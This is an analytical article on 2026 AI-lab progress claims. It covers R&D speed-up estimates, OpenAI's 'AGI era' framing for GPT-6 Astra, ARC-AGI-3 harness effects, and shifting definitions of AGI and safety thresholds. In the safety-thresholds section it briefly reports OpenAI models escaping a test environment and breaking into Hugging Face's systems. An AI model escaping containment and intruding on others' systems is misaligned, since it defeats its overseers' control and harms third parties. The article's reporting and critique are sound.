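In an interview that appeared on November 29, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. This may be consistent with the October report. AI could be doing much of the work that keeps progress at its usual pace, especially if new ideas are getting harder to find, or progress may have sped up since October. But "recursive self-improvement" suggests that each improvement helps produce further ones, and a steady index is weak evidence of that. Someone who read only the interview would probably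 get a more dramatic impression of progress than someone who read only the report.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "led". The Rundown AI reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is fairly close to OpenAI's idea of an intern. But the index partly relies on Claude's own ratings and does not measure success rates, so it cannot show which company's agents are better.

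### What outsiders have checked

METR's most detailed investigation of research speed-up took place at Anthropic, not OpenAI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

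METR estimated from the models' results that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work.

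The public also has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

Even so, the outside check revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public statement had obscured. In August the company had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same report that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in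 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A similar review at OpenAI could compare the intern announcement with the data behind it.

Epoch AI studied some of OpenAI's work from the outside, using Codex's public code. It used AI models to estimate how long each accepted code change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days included changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The analysis covers product development, which may differ a lot from research on new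 models.

In an October study, *Can AI automate Epoch?*, Epoch AI also tested leading models on realistic tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. The models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts, according to Epoch AI's summary in *AI adoption and use*. This makes OpenAI's narrow claim about well-defined tasks easier to believe, but the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would also have to do the open-ended parts.

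## What did OpenAI claim when it announced the "AGI era"?

On September 3, 2026, three days before it announced its research intern, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose development it had slowed in August because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But OpenAI did not formally declare that Astra was AGI.

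### What Brockman said and what OpenAI put in writing

Brockman presented the arrival of AGI as a personal opinion. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He also said he would "leave it up to the reader" whether Astra qualified as AGI, a remark that The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes from The Washington Post.

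Only Brockman's "we're there" plainly claimed that AGI had arrived. His other statements were weaker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quoted him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." That is a claim about what people may reasonably feel, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute it. "The AGI era" is also vague, since it could simply mean the years in which someone builds AGI. Brockman also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, which nobody could check in 2026.

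A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Without saying yes or no, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Frederic Lardinois reported the exchange for The New Stack, and Siegler reproduced it in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

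Brockman had been just as vague in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" that people define in their own ways. He said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognize, but it hadn't turned out that way. He came closest to a criterion when he described a system that behaves as you would expect "a real AI" to, learning from you and adapting to your needs. "We're there" therefore mainly means that Astra meets Brockman's own standard, which he had described only in outline.

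In writing, OpenAI made strong claims about Astra but did not call it AGI. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and used "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also concluded that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

OpenAI made perhaps the boldest written claim in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, on its user forum: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Taken literally, this conflicts with the company's own results. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of computer workflows from various professions, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit.

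Brockman's opinion is distinct from OpenAI's position, but only slightly, because he was speaking as the company's president at its own briefing about its own product. Siegler thought Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term, and expected every headline to carry the "AGI era" line. Someone who read only such a headline would reasonably assume that the company had made an announcement.

Sam Altman had already used almost the same description as a criticism when he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The episode was released on September 1, two days before the launch, according to Sources' *Trailer*. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reversed this order in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year-end"), portraying Altman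 as tempering the celebration after Brockman's announcement.

Altman's remark doesn't contradict what Brockman said Astra can do, and it fits Altman's complaint at DevDay in 2024 that the term "AGI" was overloaded. But if OpenAI's chief executive considered the term irrelevant, it is hard to see what the public was supposed to learn from hearing that the AGI era had begun.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

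The most famous number from the launch was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Brockman posted that the benchmark was "now saturated," meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best systems. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it in as few actions as possible. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another.

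The harness matters because it controls what the model can remember. A game takes many actions, and before each one the harness sends the model some record of what has happened so far. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

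With the standard harness, if a player works out on move 40 that blue tiles open doors but doesn't write it down, the player has to work it out again on move 41. OpenAI preferred two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses both.

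Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none." That was 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

According to Constantin, the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI had put them side by side in its launch table, with a footnote about Astra's settings. The fairer comparisons are within each column here:

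| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra leads by 55 points in the first column and about 62 in the second. Sol had much the same help with its memory and still scored far lower, so Constantin's headline overstates the harness's role by crediting it instead of the model. The public games seem to have been easier for Sol, which scored 13.3% on them with the standard harness, so the second column probably understates Astra's lead.

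ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get, and it seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. However, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra failed to do.

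Astra's results are impressive compared with people's. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taken the median number of actions among those who finished it. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is a fairly demanding baseline because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, so even Astra's 62.7% may be better than average, though the estimate appears to cover the public games.

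ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and ARC Prize had warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. TechRepublic, citing VentureBeat, also reported that Nvidia had reached 100% by adding sophisticated memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% unaided. If a near-perfect score were enough for AGI, Nvidia's system would also qualify.

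### The missing test of paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval. TechRepublic found it odd that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials. The tables in OpenAI's launch post contain about 40 rows of results, on tasks ranging from exploiting browser flaws to transcribing string quartets, but none for GDPval.

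There may be an innocent explanation, since companies often drop benchmarks that have become too easy, and OpenAI did report newer tests of professional work, including AutomationBench. In a later post about using Astra at work, OpenAI emphasized the cost per task and cited Terminal Bench 4.0 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Both are mainly useful for comparing models with each other, whereas the charter defines AGI by comparison with human workers.

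GDPval was the closest thing OpenAI had to a test of its own definition of AGI. Even a high score wouldn't have proved the claim, since no benchmark covers "most" valuable work. Without GDPval, the case for AGI rested on what TechRepublic called a "mosaic of specialized benchmarks."

The mosaic itself changed slightly after publication. OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, Constantin reported.

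### The case for the claim

Astra's breadth is a good reason to take Brockman seriously. OpenAI reported that this single model had set records in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, which makes it harder to call narrow than a system that beats people at one game.

Astra also contributed to two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. The goal is still to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says the number can be as low as 2. The second result was about unusually large gaps between primes, where Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs.

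These results go beyond doing well on questions with known answers. According to TMTPost, Altman expected Astra to be the first model that could meaningfully invent new things, which he considered a very AGI-like ability. That would match the longer description of Level 4, "Innovators," on OpenAI's 2024 scale.

Brockman's argument was mostly about computer use. In the Stratechery interview, he explained that agents had previously depended on "connectors," code that engineers had to write for each program. Agents couldn't use programs that offered no way to connect. A model that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard needs no connector, so it can at least attempt almost any job that a person does on a computer. This is arguably a step toward the "general" in AGI. Brockman had wanted to build such a system since 2015.

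The evidence that Astra was the turning point is weaker. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6%, only slightly above Claude Opus 5's 70.2%. Its larger advantage was speed, since it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Brockman could still be right that the AGI era had begun, but if broad ability is what counts, these scores give little support to his suggestion that history might single out Astra.

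OpenAI placed a testimonial from Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, "end of one era, start of another," above the launch post's section on science and mathematics. Burnham's sentence doesn't mention AGI, although it sounds like an endorsement, and companies choose which testimonials to publish.

### The case against it

One objection came from the Stratechery interviewer, who suggested to Brockman that AGI has something to do with learning continuously, whereas a language model does most of its learning before release. Brockman thought it mattered whether the system could learn and adapt, and regarded the method as a detail. He said the system could do this by writing notes to itself, a technique that had gone "unreasonably far."

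ARC Prize's analysis partly supports Brockman. Astra invented a compact shorthand for recording objects, rules and planned moves during the games, and it mastered new games in fewer actions than people needed. But the games are short, so ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether Astra would become noticeably better at a job over six months, as a new employee should.

TMTPost cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's long-held view that large language models cannot lead to AGI, which he thinks will require "world models," systems that learn how the world behaves. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the puzzle games into small symbolic world models. This is some evidence against a strict version of LeCun's view, but a puzzle game with a handful of rules is much simpler than the physical world.

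Axios cautioned that it was unclear how well Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors. OpenAI's video for reporters showed Astra formatting a contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court, but a company can choose which attempts to show. The AutomationBench score suggests that Astra often failed on harder workflows, but OpenAI's table gives no human score for that benchmark, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

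Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected it to fail at some "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". In his view, ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of intelligence, and there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

Walsh's standard is much stricter than OpenAI's. A system could fail a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work. So Walsh and Brockman could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

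Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, criticized OpenAI's definitions of AGI. She argued that the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgment, because wages, institutions and regulation all affect which work counts. The other definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans," does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Johnson did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge it against.

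Brockman can't easily answer this objection, since no further benchmark result would remove it. But if there is no stable standard, critics can't show that Astra falls short of AGI either. Johnson's argument is therefore better support for not announcing AGI than for the claim that it hasn't arrived.

Siegler thought the announcement distracted from OpenAI's more important statement that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If that kind of work continued and accelerated, Siegler argued, it would matter far more than a declaration of AGI.

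### Other announcements that AGI has arrived

Brockman's appeal to the judgment of later generations had a precedent. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published an essay in the magazine Noema titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here." They argued that people would one day recognize the chatbots of 2023, despite their many flaws, as the first true examples of AGI, just as people now regard ENIAC, a machine from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

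Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their argument more on the models' range than on their skill. The models could discuss almost any topic, handle many kinds of tasks and languages, and follow instructions for jobs that nobody had specifically trained them to do. Morris and colleagues placed this view at level 1 of their scale. Readers could dispute Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's criteria, but the pair had at least spelled them out. They also credited several companies' models, so the essay was less of a product announcement. If they were right, the first AGI came about three years before Astra.

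Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed more simply that "AGI has arrived" with Astra in a social media post a few days after the launch, Information Age reported. According to TMTPost, he had also told investors on an earnings call that AGI had been achieved for many tasks, and then called the milestone meaningless. A system that works only for many tasks is not fully general. Huang's endorsement is also not independent, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and profits when companies buy more chips to build such systems.

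Only days earlier, OpenAI's leaders had described AGI as farther off. In late August, chief research officer Mark Chen estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI, TMTPost reported. Altman said it was not quite there, but would have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI.

As TMTPost noted, nobody outside OpenAI can check the denominator of Chen's figure. The figure could be the share of human tasks that models can do, the share of research problems solved, or just a feeling about how much work remains. Even if everyone agreed on the measure, the last fifth might take longer than the rest. It is much more likely that Chen and Brockman were using different definitions of AGI than that OpenAI completed that last fifth in about a week.

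Altman's prediction is a goal with a deadline of December 31, 2026. But it concerns an internal system, and the test is whether Altman himself would call it AGI. OpenAI could therefore meet the goal without letting anyone outside the company see the system.

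## Have the definitions of stages changed after the fact?

A company can reach a milestone sooner by redefining it, although there can be good reasons for a new definition. Suppose Larkfield, the invented accounting company, said in March that a Level 3 system could close a small firm's monthly books with no error above $100, and now allows errors of up to $500. If it changed the limit in April, after accountants pointed out that good human juniors often make $300 mistakes, the new definition is probably better than the old one. But if it quietly changed the limit in December, after Lark-4 had made a $300 mistake in the test, it was probably just helping Lark-4 to pass.

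These cases can differ in whether the milestone became easier or harder to reach, whether the company announced the change, whether the change came before or after the system that was supposed to qualify, and who gained from it.

### OpenAI's definitions of AGI

OpenAI published its best-known definition of AGI in its 2018 charter. The charter had not changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. But OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a shorter definition in February 2023, and Sam Altman's essay *Three Observations* gave another in February 2025, after calling AGI "a weakly defined term."

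| Date | Wording | What a system would need |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | To work largely alone, and to beat people at more than half of valuable work |
| February 2023 | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | To be smarter than people overall, whether or not it can do a job alone |
| February 2025 | "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields" | To match people in many fields |

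It is hard to say whether the 2023 wording is easier to satisfy than the charter's. A system that gave brilliant answers but couldn't carry out a project might count as generally smarter than humans without being highly autonomous. One that did most jobs a little better and more cheaply than people might meet the charter's definition without seeming smarter than them.

The 2025 wording is clearly easier to meet than the charter's. "Outperform" became "at human level," "most" became "many," and the autonomy requirement disappeared. If the economy consisted of 100 equally valuable fields, a system that matched human professionals in 30 of them would arguably be AGI under the 2025 wording but fall far short under the charter. The difference matters for GPT-6 Astra because it can reasonably be said to have human-level ability in many fields, but OpenAI's launch materials did not show that it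 outperforms people at most valuable work.

OpenAI never presented the later wordings as replacements for the charter's definition, which was still on its website in June 2026. A 2024 page on the site, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, used the 2023 wording, so the site had two definitions.

OpenAI did announce a related change in its thinking in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now regarded the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The 2023 post had already described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" three and a half years before Astra's release, so OpenAI did not invent the idea to suit Astra.

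Describing AI's development as gradual is sensible, but it makes a claim to have reached AGI harder to check, because someone still has to decide which point on the continuum counts as AGI. By September 2026, even OpenAI's leaders emphasized different things, with Greg Brockman focusing on computer use and Altman on invention.

For much of the previous two years, Altman had both criticized the term "AGI" and used it in predictions. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by TIME, he said AGI would probably be developed during Donald Trump's presidency, but also that it had become "a very sloppy term." When CNBC asked him about GPT-5 and AGI in August 2025, he said AGI was "not a super useful term," according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI … is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025).

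In a Forbes profile, Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." According to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he told Forbes a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one," and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Brockman similarly called AGI a "spiritual concept" at the Astra briefing. Statements like these let a company's leaders suggest that they have built AGI without committing to a definition.

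In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that his use of "AGI" was not meant to alter the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The companies' contract had reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, so in early 2025 OpenAI had at least three meanings of the term in use, in its charter, Altman's essay and the private agreement with Microsoft.

Tech Trenches noted that OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying payments to technological progress in April 2026, before Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" in September. The change gave OpenAI one less reason to be careful with the term "AGI," though the timing doesn't show that the contract had been holding Brockman back.

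In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An easier definition of AGI would let a project meet that condition sooner, which would be a disadvantage for a company with strong rivals.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, is a newer statement of OpenAI's principles. It contains no such promise, only an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It uses the term "AGI" twice without defining it, whereas the charter defines the term and uses it 12 times.

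The bar for AGI fell without an announcement from OpenAI. Most of the change came well before Astra, so it looks more like gradual drift than an attempt to fit the definition to a particular model. OpenAI probably still benefited. Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who doubted Brockman's claim, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The company's valuation had passed $852 billion, and it was preparing to go public.

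Altman told the Sources podcast that declaring AGI would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence." He also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

### The research intern

OpenAI changed the wording of its September 2026 goal several times in 11 months. The two versions in its own announcements matter most, but the statements in between show how the company was explaining the goal before the deadline.

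| Date | Source | What the intern does | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Jakub Pachocki, on OpenAI's livestream | "Meaningfully" accelerates researchers, using a lot of computing power | Not specified |
| March 2026 | Pachocki, in MIT Technology Review | Tasks that would take a person a few days | People delegate the tasks |
| July 2026 | Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher | Most tasks, better than a human intern would | Not specified |
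| September 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | "Under human direction" |

In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to build "an autonomous AI research intern" that could take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself." This seems at first to describe a much more independent system, and someone who remembered it in September could reasonably feel that OpenAI had made the goal easier by adding human direction.

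But "by itself" comes from Heaven's explanation, not from a quotation of Pachocki. Pachocki talked about delegating tasks of a few days, and said of more advanced future systems that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals." The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that the models he already had could finish experiments in a weekend that had once taken him a week to code, but that he did not trust them with complex design work.

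The September definition is a fair reading of the original plan. Before OpenAI set the goal, Altman's *Three Observations* described a junior AI worker, a future software engineering agent that could handle most tasks of up to a couple of days but would need "lots of human supervision and direction." On the livestream, Pachocki used "autonomously" only for the larger projects that would follow the intern.

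OpenAI's intern goal became easier to meet in one respect. In October 2025, the goal included accelerating OpenAI's researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI defined the intern only by the tasks it could carry out and treated acceleration separately. It wrote that its findings were consistent with an impression "many of us have internally" that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. OpenAI may well have met the original goal too, but the new definition no longer required it to show this.

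"Direction" can also cover a lot of help. If a manager delegates a three-day task to an intern who completes it well without help, the intern has worked under direction. The same is true if the manager has to correct the work every few hours, but few people would call that delegation. OpenAI's figures showed frequent interventions on much shorter tasks, so the choice of word mattered.

The September definition was still more demanding than the standard implied by Brown's remark in July. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, a reporter for The Information asked Brown about progress toward the intern, and he replied that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Most of an intern's tasks probably take hours rather than days, so GPT-5.6 could have met that standard without being able to finish a three-day project. OpenAI could have adopted Brown's standard and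 declared success two months earlier, so it did not choose the easiest definition available.

OpenAI's new definition changed the standard a little and the emphasis more. OpenAI linked to the original announcement but did not mention that the wording had changed. It published the new definition after it had the system, and reporting success on time was good for its reputation. On three of the four questions, this pattern should make outsiders suspicious, but the original goal was so vague that the new definition could not lower the standard much.

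The wording of the next goal is already changing, this time before the system exists. On the OpenAI livestream, Pachocki promised a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The September post kept the date but dropped "fully" and described the goal as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision." There is a good safety reason for this change, since OpenAI wrote in the same post that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. But a supervised researcher is easier to build than a fully automated one, so if OpenAI announces success in 2028, people will need to know which of the two it built.

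### Alibaba's second stage

Eddie Wu gave two accounts of Alibaba's roadmap about six weeks apart. In the September 2025 keynote, the second stage was "autonomous action," which Wu said AI had already reached. AGI was not one of the three stages. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs, Wu said achieving AGI seemed inevitable and called it a new beginning on the way to superintelligence.

On November 7, Wu spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. This time Wu called the second stage "the transition toward Artificial General Intelligence" and believed that "we are now at its very beginning." *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), a TMTPost article, includes the transcript.

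The content of the stage had hardly changed. In both speeches its defining feature was "assisting humans," and the examples were agents that handle digital tasks and control some physical devices. Wu had given the stage a grander name but claimed slightly less progress through it. He also sounded more cautious about the third stage. In September he said the path to superintelligence was becoming clearer "before our eyes," but in November he placed superintelligence "far in the future."

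The article's summary confused a transition toward AGI with AGI itself. It listed AGI as the second stage and reported that, according to Wu, AGI was "no longer just a concept but a present reality." The transcript contains no claim that strong. Wu did make the mistake easy, because later in the speech he summed up the path as running from intelligent emergence "to AGI and ultimately to ASI," which sounds like a list of the three stages.

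Some of the difference between the speeches may come from translation, and TMTPost edited its transcript for clarity and brevity, so a change in a single word is weak evidence. But the change of name seems too large to be a translation error.

Nobody in the November transcript acknowledges that the stage had a new name. Entering the second stage was no harder than before, but finishing it now presumably requires AGI. Wu had already said that AI was in this stage before the name changed, so the earlier claim gained a more impressive label without any new evidence.

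Alibaba probably gained a little from this. Both speeches then argued for giant cloud platforms like Alibaba's. In Wuzhen, Wu also mentioned a Chinese State Council plan for a new stage of "smart" economic and social development by 2035 and said he was confident the country could achieve it. "AGI" is a much more familiar goal than "autonomous action" to an audience interested in national policy.

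### Changes to safety thresholds

A company that wants to announce a milestone gains from a low bar, but risk thresholds trigger safeguards, so a company that wants to avoid those gains from a high one. If a threshold moves from "helps a novice build a weapon" to "helps an expert build a weapon much faster," fewer models will cross it, and the company can release more of them without extra protections. A company can also leave the threshold unchanged and weaken the measures it must take when a model reaches it.

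Anthropic has changed what its levels do. In the 2023 policy, the levels described in advance how protections would become stricter as models improved. The 2026 policy still has capability thresholds, but its levels cover only existing models, so readers can no longer use them to find out what a more capable model will require.

Anthropic explained publicly that its test results had become too ambiguous to show how risky its models were. This is a real reason to change a policy, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But Anthropic made the change after the old system was already becoming difficult to apply to its models, and the change gave it more flexibility. The same facts could have supported a stricter response, such as treating a model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise.

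In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described revision as a "built-in principle" of its Preparedness Framework, meant to keep the framework from becoming rigid as particular safety approaches become obsolete.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training, and later reported that it had raised its safety and alignment standards and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. These changes took up computing time and delayed some of its work, so they are hard to explain as self-serving, although OpenAI also needed to show that it was acting after such a public failure.

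OpenAI also applied its highest cybersecurity threshold, "critical", to Astra despite the disadvantages to itself. Axios reported that the designation means a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A company determined to avoid its own rules would probably have argued that Astra fell just short. But the label also had a benefit for OpenAI, since it signals to customers that a model is extremely capable.

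Standards can loosen again after public attention has passed. Information Age reported at Astra's launch that OpenAI planned to introduce less restrictive safeguards "in the coming weeks," after testing the model with partners. *Our principles* describes a similar approach of starting cautiously and loosening constraints as evidence accumulates. That is reasonable if OpenAI publishes the evidence, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether looser safeguards are justified or just convenient.

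### Why early definitions need correcting

People who define technology that doesn't exist yet will get some of the definitions wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In 2019 the company at first withheld the model for fear of malicious use. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that this worry was "obviously" misplaced in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. If OpenAI had kept its original idea of what was dangerous, it would now be withholding models far weaker than the ones people run on their own computers.

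*Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that some of OpenAI's five levels of 2024, meant as stages on the path to human-level AI, would actually be superhuman. A Level 2 system that solved problems like a person with a doctorate would also have superhuman recall, know many more fields and work much faster. A Level 4 system that came up with innovations humans had missed might already count as a superintelligence. If this is right, correcting the names would make the roadmap more accurate.

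OpenAI also considered the levels a work in progress from the start and never promised that they were final. This is a good defense against the charge that it broke a promise, but a weaker one against the charge that it misled people. People who have been warned that definitions may change still need to be told when they do. Otherwise, they can't know whether a system that reached Level 3 in January would still be at Level 3 in June.

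In *Our principles*, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. The promise does not clearly cover the meaning of AGI or of an automated researcher. OpenAI could extend it with little effort by publishing a dated list of its definitions, with a sentence explaining each change. The list would make it much easier to distinguish corrections from convenient adjustments.

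### Do skeptics move the goalposts too?

Defenders of AI companies often make the opposite complaint, that once a machine succeeds at something, skeptics decide it didn't require intelligence after all. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* described this happening with early computers. Their abilities were powerful but narrow, so people began to reserve the word "intelligence" for what machines still couldn't do, such as logical reasoning and communicating in natural language. Later systems learned to do most of those things.

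The meaning of "AGI" has shifted in a similar way. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, to keep the two apart. The leading AI companies, according to Musser, are now trying to remove that boundary. Some older definitions of AGI were met years ago, while others require essential abilities that today's systems still lack.

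Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI when it was deeply unfashionable, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." For those researchers, the important word was "general." Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, complained that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. He argued that skill and generality are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On this view, the skeptics changed the definition by adding a requirement for high skill to a term that was originally about generality.

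After Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived, the researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, consultants at Forrester agreed that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement. But they also criticized Marcus for shifting the debate to ten requirements from a bet after he had helped develop a published definition of AGI. They thought several of those requirements looked more like superintelligence.

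Forrester has a point, because a critic who objects to missing definitions should apply their own consistently. However, the terms of a bet are normally fixed in writing before anyone knows the result. If Marcus agreed to the ten requirements before Astra existed, he already had two standards, and using the stricter one is a smaller offense than changing a standard after seeing the result.

Skeptics also have a respectable reason for raising the bar. People choose a test because they think passing it requires some broader ability. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, because people who played it well had to reason and plan. Then programs that could do nothing else beat the world champion, so it was reasonable for critics to decide that chess had been a poor test.

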